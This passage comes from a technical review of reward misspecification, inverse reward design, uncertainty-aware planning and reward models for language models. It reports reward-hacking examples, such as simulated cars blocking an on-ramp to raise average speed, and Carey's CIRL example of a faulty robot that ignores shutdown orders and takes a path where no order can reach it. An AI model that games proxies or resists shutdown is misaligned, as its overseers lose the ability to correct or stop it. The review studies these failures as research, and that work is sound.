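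If the robot doesn't know about that test, it keeps p at 0.5 and makes a pointless detour every time. Tempering does not help, because the robot thinks a designer who minds lava and one who doesn't were equally likely to write this proxy, and equal likelihoods stay equal at any power. The error is in the assumed training environment, which the literal reading never uses. The average costs in the four possible cases are:

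| Did the designer test on lava? | What the robot assumes | Average cost with inference | Average cost with the literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No lava in training | 4 | 5 |
| No | Lava in training | 5 | 5 |
| Yes | Lava in training | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Yes | No lava in training | 4 | 0.03 |

The robot gains 1 point from inference when it correctly assumes that training had no lava, and loses 4 when that assumption is wrong. This balance depends on how bad lava could be. If lava could take away 100 points, crossing untested lava would lose 50 on average, so inference would gain 46 points when the assumption is right and still lose 4 when it is wrong.

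A robot with an incomplete record of the designer's tests can average over possible training environments, much as it can average over values of β. With lava at 10 points, it should cross once it is about 20% sure that the designer tested on lava, but with lava at 100 points, it would have to be 92% sure.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared literal planning with inference in a grid they called Lavaland. The true reward favours reaching a target quickly, staying off grass and avoiding lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers ran four conditions, which differ in what the robot can perceive:

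| Condition | What the robot perceives | How lava can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The weight on lava had no effect in training |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agree in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, which vary with the terrain | A reward fitted to the three safe terrains gives lava an arbitrary value |
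| Classifier | The output of a classifier for the three safe terrains | The classifier has no category for lava |

In the first two conditions, the researchers picked the proxy at random. In the other two, they started from a proxy that gave 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For the raw observations, they fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of these terrains.

They measured the share of runs in which the robot stepped on lava. One robot planned with the proxy as written. The others inferred a distribution over rewards, using one of the two approximations to the normaliser, and planned for the worst reward in a sample from that distribution. The paper shows the shares only in a bar chart, without printed figures. In the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, the robots that inferred a distribution hit lava less often than the one that used the proxy as written.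 Results were essentially the same with raw observations, although the designer had never built an indicator for lava.

The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The classifier labels each square separately, so it has a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target. Inference also did worse, because the robot had to reason about training behaviour in terms of the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the observations.

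The experiment covers only the case where training had no lava and the robot knew this. Lava was always bad, and the measure ignores the length of detours, so a robot that refused to enter any unfamiliar square would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava.

### How literal proxies fail

The main argument against the literal reading is that a capable agent exploits the gaps in a proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe self-driving cars that are meant to keep a highway flowing but are rewarded for average speed. The cars learn to block the on-ramp so that no slow traffic can merge. In another task, the agent sets pandemic lockdown policy under a proxy that leaves out the political downsides of lockdowns, and it keeps strict rules in place even when infections are low.

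*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects anecdotes of this sort, concludes that a new objective should stay untrusted even after extensive experimentation. Designers, however, usually trust a proxy once it passes tests. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) adds a reason why tests can mislead. It studies nine faulty proxies across four environments, some of which put the wrong weights on the right things, some of which measure the wrong thing, and some of which measure the right thing over too narrow a range. With some of these proxies, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly as its model grew larger. A designer who approved of a small model's behaviour may therefore have learned little about a larger one trained on the same proxy. Inverse reward design handles this better, provided the agent knows how the small model behaved, because it treats the designer's approval as evidence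 about that behaviour and not about the proxy's weights.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) extends the argument to written instructions. Prompts leave out requirements that users take for granted, so an agent can follow a prompt literally and still violate the user's intent. The paper cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, summarising it as a proof that a proxy is safe from hacking only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant. The summary should also exempt proxies that rank all behaviour exactly as the true reward does. The theorem concerns whether an exploit exists, not how easily an agent will find it or how much harm the exploit will do.

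Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a much stronger claim about harm. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes and compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot run by an untrained network knows nothing about its surroundings or its designer's wishes, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that optimises a randomly chosen reward knows its surroundings very well and will rearrange them to suit that reward, which will probably be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic when its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

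They argue that under natural conditions a sufficiently capable agent will end up below the threshold with virtually any fixed proxy. Avoiding this would require a proxy that carries an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. A designer who sends the agent k bits conveys at most k bits of information, so 200 yes-or-no answers convey at most 200 bits.

The argument against the literal reading is limited in two ways. First, Marklund and colleagues assume that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. A designer who edits the proxy after watching the agent in that environment breaks this assumption. Second, their results also cover rewards learned from data, so inferring a single reward and then optimising it is no safer than optimising the proxy. They also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes,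 which suggests that the literal reading is most defensible for weak agents.

### Keeping the proxy and correcting it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues begin with the literal reading and depart from it as evidence arrives. They write the reward as the proxy plus a correction g, which starts at zero:

corrected reward = proxy + g

The agent trains on the current reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The agent then fits g to all the comparisons collected so far and trains again. Because one side of each comparison comes from the agent's latest behaviour, the person sees the exploits the agent has found.

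Two penalties keep the correction small. One discourages changing the rewards of trajectories that the proxy already ranks as the person does. The other applies when the proxy and the person disagree, and discourages changing the reward of the trajectory the person preferred. On the highway, for example, the proxy ranks a run with a blocked ramp above one with normal traffic, but the person prefers normal traffic. The agent could fix this by raising the reward for normal traffic or lowering it for the blocked ramp, and the penalty favours lowering it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this direction because most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that overvalues something.

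They tested the method on simulated lockdown policy, insulin dosing, highway traffic and a small grid in which an agent waters tomatoes. It matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks and, except in the traffic task, it beat each one by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. The alternatives included learning a reward from comparisons alone and optimising the proxy while staying close to the reference policy. The corrected reward also led to better behaviour than the reference policy's in every task. But in the insulin task, performance eventually fell when training continued long after the corrections stopped.

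In these experiments the comparisons came from simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model, which the method also assumes. The results show that the method can repair a bad proxy, but not that it works when the person is biased. Suppose the proxy correctly makes B worth 1 more than A, but the person in the running example picks A 60% of the time. The two penalties shrink over successive rounds, so the correction would eventually fit the comparisons and make A worth about 0.4 more than B. A designer who trusts the proxy more than the comparisons could keep the penalties large, but this would leave some real faults in the proxy uncorrected.

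### A simpler human model as the fallback

An agent can also fall back by assuming less about the person while still inferring the reward. Milli and Dragan studied this choice in 2019. Their "literal" robot assumes that the person is simply doing the task, while their "pedagogic" robot assumes that the person is trying to teach. The term "literal" can mislead, because this robot has no proxy to take literally.

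In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and must infer whether walking on grass is allowed. If it is, a person who is just doing the task walks on it half the time, and a person who is teaching always does, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out 50% sure that grass is forbidden, and the person stays on the pavement. The literal robot becomes 67% sure. The pedagogic robot becomes certain, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person wasn't teaching, that certainty is unjustified and the conclusion may be wrong.

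Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in any game in which the person and the robot share the same payoff U. Let H₀ be the literal person and R₀ the robot that responds best to H₀. Let H₁ be the pedagogic person, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has three steps. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with H₁. By definition, H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so no other robot does better with H₀. A robot that can't tell whether a person is literal or teaching therefore has a better worst case if it is literal. The pedagogic robot is the better choice only if the person is likely enough to be teaching.

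Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Participants moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible rewards. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and that the learner's points would be added to their bonus.

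As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Unexpectedly, when people were teaching, the literal robot guessed their reward slightly more often than the pedagogic robot did, although the difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot did better, as expected, with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so real teachers must depart from the model in some way that affects how well the robots do.

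Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the teachers were not really teaching. The pedagogic model described only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better description for 89.7% of the other group. They tried two mixtures of the models:

| How the simulated people behave | Pedagogic robot's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70% of people teach and the rest don't | 90% |
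| Everyone teaches in half of their moves | 97% |
| Each person teaches in a share of moves fitted to their own data | 90% |

None of these mixtures had much effect on the literal robot. But even at 90% the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal one, so the mixtures explain only part of its poor performance with real teachers. Milli and Dragan also had the pedagogic robot use the mixture of moves as its human model. This model predicted people far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses did not improve, which is consistent with their finding that a better predictor can be worse for inference.

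They conclude that the literal robot is more robust to departures that nobody has identified. Their evidence comes from one small grid and one model of teaching. Their proof compares only two human models, so it doesn't imply that the simpler model is always safer. The Boltzmann model is simpler than a model with inattention, but it is the one that leads to the wrong reward for the person in the running example.

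### Obedience as a fallback

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot whose owner orders an action at every step. The robot can follow the order, or infer the owner's reward from all the orders so far and take the best action under that reward. With a correct model, a robot that acts on the average of its posterior never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys, and it does better if the owner sometimes gives bad orders. In their example, a self-driving car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident.

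A wrong model can reverse this advantage. Suppose a delivery robot's list of features contains only travel time, and it can take routes of five, seven or nine minutes. The owner orders the seven-minute route because it is quieter. The seven-minute route is never the best choice, whatever weight the robot puts on travel time, so the robot will treat the order as a slip and take another route. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, robots with missing features often did worse than they would have by always obeying. Robots with extra, irrelevant features still did better than they would have by always obeying, and they obeyed more often than robots with the right list.

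Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. Bobu and colleagues found that a longer list of possible rewards also carries a risk, because it is more likely to contain a wrong one that happens to fit. The two findings are compatible because Milli's simulated robots with extra features saw many varied orders, whereas Bobu's robot arm, which misread a path around a person's body, learned from one demonstration.

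The 2017 paper also contains a test for missing features. The robot uses the maximum likelihood reward, the one that makes the orders most probable. After a single order, this reward recommends the ordered action whenever any reward could. The test has three steps:

1. The robot obeys the first B orders.
2. For each of them, it works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever received.
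3. If its own choice matches the order nearly every time, it switches to inference, and otherwise it goes on obeying.

When the robot used the first ten orders for the test, it did better than a robot without the test if features were missing, and just as well if none were. Using the maximum likelihood reward also helps if the owner follows the Boltzmann model with an unknown β, because a wrong β only rescales the estimated reward and leaves the robot's actions unchanged.

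The test misses bias. In the running example, the person chooses between A and B, each of which is best under some reward, so every choice passes the test. The robot would then switch to inference and always deliver A. Had it obeyed instead, it would have delivered B in 40% of cases and earned 0.4 more per choice on average than by always delivering A. A robot that knew about the inattention would earn 1 more.

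Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a faulty robot may not fall back at all. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what it is. In Carey's example, the robot's reward formula has a sign error 10% of the time. In half of those cases, the robot takes an action that it values at 54 but is really worth −50. It would carry on even if ordered to shut down, because its formula favours doing so. The harmful action has a probability of 5% and lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Since the person can never gain more than 2 points, the average is negative whatever orders they give.

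If programmers make the robot shut down on command regardless of its beliefs, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal by a path where nobody can give the order, the faulty version takes it. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes a robot without the fault shut down too. He argues for robots that obey a shutdown order as long as one small, verified part of the program works. He also objects that a system that handles only some kinds of misspecification will still resist correction for the others.

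### What should trigger each fallback

Besides the proxy and the person's orders, an agent can fall back on its prior, on behaviour like that in training, on doing nothing or on asking. Each suits a different kind of doubt:

| Fallback | When to use it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy as written | The designer probably tested this situation with an agent of similar ability | The situation is new or the agent is much more capable |
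| Orders | The person's orders fit no reward the agent can represent | The person is mistaken or absent |
| The prior | One input makes no sense under any listed reward | The prior is poor |
| Training-like behaviour | Something new has appeared, but a familiar option remains | Every option is new |
| Inaction | No option is familiar and nobody can answer | Standing still does harm |
| Asking | Plausible rewards recommend different actions | The agent is wrongly confident, or the answers are unreliable |

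Most of these triggers depend on the agent noticing a problem. In the stronger version of the running example, the person overlooks B 83% of the time and picks A in 17 of 20 choices instead of 12. These look like the choices of someone who wants A, so they would not set off a fallback. The agent would need other evidence to notice the problem, such as a test with a known reward.

When the robot of Bobu and colleagues cannot explain a push, it returns to its prior. In their 2018 paper, they regard learning less from such pushes as only a first step. They would like the robot to identify the missing feature and add it to its list, but one push gives very little evidence about which feature is missing.

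A robot can fall back on behaving as it did in training, which keeps the behaviour the designer saw but discards the reward weights that produced it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues arrived at this fallback because a robot that plans for the worst possible reward needs a reference point, a behaviour that counts as zero under every reward. The robot tends towards that behaviour when the rewards disagree. If the reference is the starting position, an uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If it is the average feature totals from training, the robot tries to match those totals, which contain no lava. In a preliminary comparison, the training totals worked best. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since a route without lava usually existed, and they expect the best reference to depend on the situation.

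In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid can safely do nothing, because the grid will carry on under its human operators. Doing nothing is not safe for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

Asking is worth the most when the agent is undecided. In the lava example with p = 0.5, a truthful answer lets the robot take the detour only when it needs to, which cuts its average loss from 4 points to 2. If the robot wrongly believes that the designer tested on lava, p is 0.0025 and the question seems worth only about 0.015 points, so the robot won't ask, although it has as much to learn as before.

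In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) designed a method for questioning a designer who has false beliefs about the robot's world. In their example, a designer wants the robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has mixed up the switches. A reward for pressing the switch the designer has in mind leads to an unsafe state. They argue that no reward would both satisfy this designer and work in the real world, so looking for the true reward is a mistake. That conclusion depends on attaching the reward to the switches, because a reward for reaching the safe state would lead the robot to the right switch whatever the designer believed.

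Their robot uses the designer's beliefs about the world to work out what the designer expected to happen. It finds the states that no optimal behaviour under the proxy would visit, given those beliefs, and treats them as possibly forbidden. It treats states that every optimal behaviour would visit as possible goals. If the robot can reach all the possible goals without entering a possibly forbidden state, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks about the states in its way.

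In five kinds of grid at four sizes each, the robot needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which could not ask questions, violated an average of between 0.9 and 6 of the designer's expectations. The comparison is better evidence about the value of asking than about inference, because the simplified version skipped the posterior over rewards. The robot also knew the designer's beliefs exactly and always received correct answers. Assuming correct answers is less demanding here than it would be for questions about reward weights, since a designer who has mixed up two switches can still tell the robot which state to avoid.

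## What each remedy changes once the agent has to act

Suppose the agent in the running example now has to order two items for the person, each of which can be A or B. The person prefers B but often overlooks it, and has picked A in 12 of 20 choices. Each wrong item loses 1, so ordering two As loses 2 if θ_B is true.

### Acting on the average reward

An agent that maximises expected reward scores each course of behaviour ξ under every reward hypothesis and weights the scores by the hypotheses' probabilities. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the agent can average the weights first and get the same result:

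Σ P(θ | data) (θ · φ(ξ)) = θ̄ · φ(ξ)

Here θ̄ is the posterior mean of the weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, because of this equivalence, planning in expectation ignores the uncertainty that the inference computed. Two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same behaviour, however wide they are.

In the running example, the average advantage of A over B is P(θ_A) − P(θ_B) per item. It is 0.999 after ordinary updating, about two thirds after tempering with η = 0.2 or averaging over two values of β, and 0.08 with a residual hypothesis of random choice. All of these are positive, so all four agents order two As. Given the same 20 choices, the only agent so far that would order B is the one that includes inattention among its human models, and it is only 54% sure.

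A wider posterior can change what the agent orders if a compromise is available, like the detour round the lava. Suppose ordering a third product loses 0.5 in total, whether θ_A or θ_B is true. After tempering, the agent expects to lose 0.34 by ordering two As, so it still orders them. With the residual hypothesis, it expects to lose 0.92 by ordering two As, so it orders the third product instead.

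The posterior mean reward is enough to choose actions only if the agent can't learn anything more. Marklund and colleagues begin the proof of their warning about fixed rewards with a proxy that equals the expected true reward given that proxy. A correctly computed posterior mean has this property. Among other mitigations, they propose continuing to update the reward after deployment, using the designer's reactions, answers to the agent's questions and evidence from the environment.

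### When a question is worth asking

A truthful answer lets the agent place the right order, so the answer is worth the loss the agent expects if it doesn't ask. An agent about to order two As expects to lose 2 × P(θ_B), which is 0.0007 after ordinary updating, 0.34 after tempering, 0.33 after averaging and 0.92 with the residual hypothesis. If the person's time spent answering counts as a loss of 0.1, the last three agents ask and the first, like the overconfident robot in the lava example, does not.

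These figures are for an answer that is certain to be right. If the person answers correctly 88% of the time, the answer is worth 0.098 to the tempered agent and 0.096 to the averaging agent. Both values are below the 0.1 penalty for asking, so neither agent would ask. The answer is worth 0.68 to the agent with the residual hypothesis, which still asks.

Tempering can also make the question worthless to the agent. If the agent applies η = 0.2 to the answer as well as to the choices, an answer of B lowers the log-odds for θ_A only from 1.6 to 1.2, and the agent orders two As whatever the person says. An agent that distrusts a person's choices but has reason to trust their answers more should therefore temper the choices and use a higher power for the answers.

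Barlas and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that pick the question with the highest expected information gain. As the learning rate approaches zero, the gain the agent expects from any question also approaches zero. In their test closest to reward inference, the learner asked a simulated consumer to choose between pairs of baskets of goods. With the likelihood raised to the power 0.6, its errors were low after ten questions whether or not the model was right. In a drug-dosing task with a power of 0.2, predictions got worse as the learner collected more data from a source that did not fit its model, and a higher power worked better. When the dosing model was right, the tempered learner did worse than ordinary Bayes because it learned too slowly.

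Asking is less valuable when the person can correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose returning a wrong order leaves the person with the right items at a total loss of 0.2. The tempered agent then expects to lose 0.03 by ordering first, and the agent with the residual hypothesis expects to lose 0.09, so neither would accept a loss of 0.1 to ask. But this depends on the person noticing the mistake, and someone who overlooks B may not.

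Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into an assistant based on a language model. The assistant keeps a weighted list of things the user might mean. For each, it simulates the user's answer to a question, or the user's correction if it acts at once, and estimates how well it could then do. It asks only if asking has the higher net value. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct its answers, it often found no advantage in asking first. The users were simulated by language models, so the study did not test how well the assistant predicts real people's answers.

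#### Choosing the question

An agent that decides to ask must also choose what to ask. Mindermann and colleagues had theirs choose the question with the highest expected information gain about the true reward:

gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | θ) ]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is high when the agent can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew the true reward, which keeps the agent from choosing questions the person would answer at random.

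In their version of inverse reward design, each question offers the designer a small set of reward functions. In the flight-shopping example, the agent already knows that the designer dislikes layovers but not whether she minds overnight flights. It offers her two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would lead the agent to buy a $6 flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the $8 flight, which reveals that she dislikes overnight flights, something her original proxy could not show. The method also helps when the human model is in doubt, because the agent knows exactly which options she chose from. In simulations, even randomly chosen small sets led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and sets chosen to be informative did better still.

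Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that information gain ignores what the agent will do with the answer. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the person's preferred item is worth 1 more than the other or 3 more. Asking how much more it is worth could yield as much information as asking which item they prefer, but the answer would never change which item the agent picks.

Information gain is also computed from the posterior, so an agent that is confidently wrong about a reward weight expects to learn little about it and asks about something else. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with this by widening only the parts of the belief that came from poor teaching. In its example, a person shows a robot how to carry coffee, keeping the cup away from the laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot uses an earlier method to sort features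 into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It keeps its belief about the laptop, discards what it inferred about people, and holds the weights on irrelevant features near zero. In effect, this is tempering with η = 1 for some features and η = 0 for others.

In simulations with a robot arm, the corrected belief led to 13.0% more reward than standard question selection after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. A study with 12 people also found a significant improvement, and a further improvement when the robot told people which feature to focus on. In that study, the robot knew which features had been poorly taught. In the simulations it had to infer this, and when it wrongly discarded a well-taught feature, it started at a disadvantage that only more answers could remove.

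Telling people what to focus on also had a drawback. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the reward peaked after a few questions and then fell, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

### Planning for the worse hypotheses

An agent that can't ask which item is right can still hedge. Suppose it orders two items, and each right item is worth 1 and each wrong item 0. Ordering two As earns 2 if A is right and 0 if B is right, while ordering one of each earns 1 in both cases. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore orders one of each.

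The agent can plan for the worst reward in a sample from its posterior, as the robots in the lava experiments did. The width of the posterior then matters because it determines which hypotheses enter the sample. In a sample of 100, θ_B has about a 3% chance of appearing after ordinary updating but is practically certain to appear after tempering. Once both hypotheses are in the sample, their probabilities make no difference, so the agent orders one of each whether it is 54% or 83% sure of θ_A.

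The worst case also depends on which option is assigned zero reward. If the agent measures every reward relative to B, two Bs earn 0 under both hypotheses and each A earns 1 or −1, so the agent orders two Bs. If it measures relative to A, it orders two As. The person's choices can't be used to determine the right zero point, since in the Boltzmann model they depend only on differences in reward. The ranking by expected reward doesn't depend on the zero point, because adding a constant to every option under a hypothesis shifts all the expected rewards equally.

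Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compared three reference points. Two were described earlier as fallbacks, the starting position and the average feature totals from training. The training averages did best. The third is the logarithm of Σ exp(reward) over all trajectories. Subtracting it from each trajectory's reward controls for how much reward is available under a given hypothesis. In the running example the sum is the same for θ_A and θ_B, so the agent orders one of each.

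How often the agent takes the minimum made a bigger difference than the reference point:

- For a whole trajectory, the agent finds the single reward in its sample under which the trajectory scores lowest.
- For each time step, the agent may use a different reward at every step, whichever is lowest there, and adds up the results.

A path might cross two unfamiliar squares that one sampled reward scores as 5 and −5 and another as −5 and 5. The path totals 0 under both rewards, so its worst case as a whole is 0, but taking the worst case at each square separately gives −10. Although this per-step rule is more pessimistic, it was substantially more robust in the lava experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because only a limited number of rewards are sampled. If a given terrain looks bad in one sampled reward out of ten, independently of the others, and the agent draws 20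 rewards, there is a 68% chance that each of three terrains looks bad in at least one of them. That is enough for the per-step rule to count all three as bad, whereas the whole-path rule needs a single reward that makes all three look bad, which has a 2% chance.

Worst-case planning treats good surprises as dangers too, as with the pot of gold that the lava robot would avoid. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They propose a compromise that maximises

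λ E[reward] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[reward]

The conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, is the average reward over the worst part of the posterior, which is the worst 5% when α = 0.95. When the weight λ is 1, the agent acts on the posterior mean, and when λ is 0, it considers only that worst part. Brown and colleagues chose CVaR over the 5% quantile because the quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are and is much harder to optimise. Optimising CVaR reduces to a linear program, which a laptop can solve for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

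With α = 0.95, the tempered and averaging agents order two As if λ is above about 0.6 and one of each if it is below. The agent with the residual hypothesis orders two As only if λ is above 0.92. After ordinary updating, the agent orders two As at every λ, because θ_B makes up so little of the worst 5% that the tail still averages 1.99. Risk aversion therefore does not help an agent whose human model has made it falsely confident. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method is robust only to the uncertainty the agent has and does not guarantee safety.

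One test of the method used a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Leaving an old machine alone is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. At λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. At λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values gave up a little average reward for much better results in the worst cases.

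In a second test, the agent saw one demonstration that kept to white squares, then had to plan from a corner where the shortest way out crossed red squares. Brown and colleagues also tried scoring the agent by how much better it did than the demonstrator. With this scoring, the agent avoided red completely at λ = 0. In the running example, the same scoring at λ = 0 would make the tempered agent copy the person and order A 60% of the time, because any other proportion does worse than the person under one of the two hypotheses.

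The linear program needs a finite list of states and actions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions.

### Measuring calibration and conservatism

Calibration is hard to measure on real people because nobody knows their true reward to compare with the agent's belief. In a simulation, the designer draws a true reward from the prior, simulates a person who pursues it with a known bias, lets the agent infer the reward, and repeats this many times.

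One measure is coverage, or how often the agent's 95% set contains the true reward. Some methods use it to set η. The 95% set is the smallest set of hypotheses that holds at least 95% of the agent's belief. In one simulation, θ_A and θ_B are equally common, every person overlooks B 55% of the time, and the agent sees 20 choices. Ordinary updating at β = 2 gives only 62% coverage, while η = 0.2 gives 87%. Coverage means little without the size of the sets, because an agent that never learned anything would reach 100% by always listing both hypotheses.

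For more detail, the designer plots a reliability curve, grouping the runs by the probability that the agent stated and showing how often it was right in each group. In this simulation, the ordinary agent is at least 98% sure of one hypothesis unless the choices split ten to ten. It is practically always right when it is sure of θ_B, but only about 57% of the time when it is sure of θ_A. A single curve for both hypotheses would not show this difference.

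Tempering improves the coverage, but not at every point on the curve. After exactly 12 choices of A, the tempered agent gives θ_A a probability of 83%. In the simulation, θ_A is true in about one in 40,000 of those runs, because people with this bias who want A almost always pick it more than 12 times.

That figure depends on which kinds of people are simulated. If half the simulated people notice both options but choose erratically, with β = 0.4, θ_A is true in 45% of the runs with 12 choices of A. If a designer simulates only people who fit the agent's human model, the agent will appear well calibrated whatever real people are like. It is safer to simulate several kinds of people and report the results for each.

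Mindermann and colleagues measured regret in new environments and the entropy of the agent's belief. Their simulated designer followed the agent's model exactly, with β = 0.5 for both, so they did not test a wrong human model. They tested a wrong list of hypotheses by giving the designer a reward with interactions between features while the agent considered only weighted sums. The agent's entropy was low but its regret was high, so an agent can be confident in a wrong reward, and detecting the error requires a comparison with the true reward.

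Conservatism is easiest to measure in runs where the human model is right, so caution is unnecessary. The designer can add up the reward the agent loses by hedging, compared with an agent that uses ordinary updating, and count the questions it asks. If each question reduces the reward by 0.1, an agent using coarsening with a = 1.5 asks before every order, even if the person has picked A 20 times out of 20. The agent with the residual hypothesis asks nothing if the person has picked A 18 times out of 20.

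Those questions reduce the reward by 0.1 per order when the person wants A, and raise it by 2 when the person wants B but has led the agent to A. If the answers are truthful, always asking is worthwhile when more than one order in twenty would otherwise be wrong.

### The remedies side by side

The table applies each remedy to the running example, with 60% of the choices going to A. The expected regret is the agent's own estimate of how much it will lose from possibly ranking two items in the wrong order. If getting a truthful answer lowers the agent's reward by 0.1, the agent asks wherever the expected regret is above 0.1.

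| Remedy | P(θ_A), 20 choices | Expected regret, 20 choices | P(θ_A), 200 choices | Expected regret, 200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 2) | 0.9997 | 0.0007 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 |
| Tempering, η = 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.34 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 |
| Coarsening, a = 10 | 0.935 | 0.13 | 0.978 | 0.04 |
| Coarsening, a = 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Averaging over β = 0.4 and 2 | 0.83 | 0.33 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 |
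| The same, with inattention on the list | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The same, after 20 prize choices | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Residual hypothesis (random choice, 5%) | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rejecting a list that fits badly and returning to the prior | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Literal reading of a proxy that favours B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that takes the proxy literally chooses well only if the proxy favours the better option. If the designer had written a proxy that favours A, the agent would be just as certain and would lose 2. Of the agents that learn from choices, only the one that also saw the prize test clearly favours B.

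Tempering with a fixed power and averaging over β both make the agent ask after 20 choices but stop asking after 200, even though its belief is no better founded by then. If the person overlooks B so often that they pick A in 17 of the 20 choices, most of these agents stop asking immediately. Without a prize test, only an agent that uses coarsening with a = 1.5 would still ask.

These results suggest an order in which to try the remedies:

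1. Find out whether the designer has tested this situation with an agent of similar ability. If so, the written reward may be good enough, and the agent avoids the risks of inference.
2. Test the human model on tasks where the reward is known, and vary how the options appear. This is the only step that can reveal a bias that looks like a preference.
3. Put any bias that the tests reveal on the list of human models and average over the list, using the test results to set the weights.
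4. Give each source of evidence its own residual hypothesis. It costs little when the model is right, and it lets a trustworthy source outweigh a broken one.
5. Temper whatever doubt remains, such as repeated records of one decision or small distortions of known size. Choose a power that falls as data accumulate, and set it separately for choices and answers.
6. Decide last how the agent should hedge and when it should ask. Both depend on the agent knowing that it is uncertain, so neither can make up for skipping the earlier steps.

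## The same remedies in reward models for language models

Developers of language models infer rewards from people's choices on a much larger scale than the robot and grid experiments did. They show annotators a prompt with two answers, ask which is better, and collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these choices. They use the choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer to any prompt. They then train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

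### Training on pairwise choices

Write x for a prompt, y⁺ for the answer an annotator chose, y⁻ for the other answer and r for the score. Over n choices, training minimises

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Maximum-likelihood training finds the scores that make annotators' choices most probable under the Boltzmann model for two options with β = 1, which this field calls the Bradley-Terry model. The result is a single best-fitting reward with no posterior around it. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), most developers of reward models have unknowingly assumed this idealised annotator.

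For a single annotator, fixing β at 1 is harmless because the network can rescale its scores to fit. But the same β applies to every annotator. Suppose half of them have β = 4 and the other half choose at random. The group then picks the better answer 74.1% of the time when it is better by one unit and 75.0% when it is better by two. The log-odds are 1.05 and 1.10, so a gap twice as large looks barely larger.

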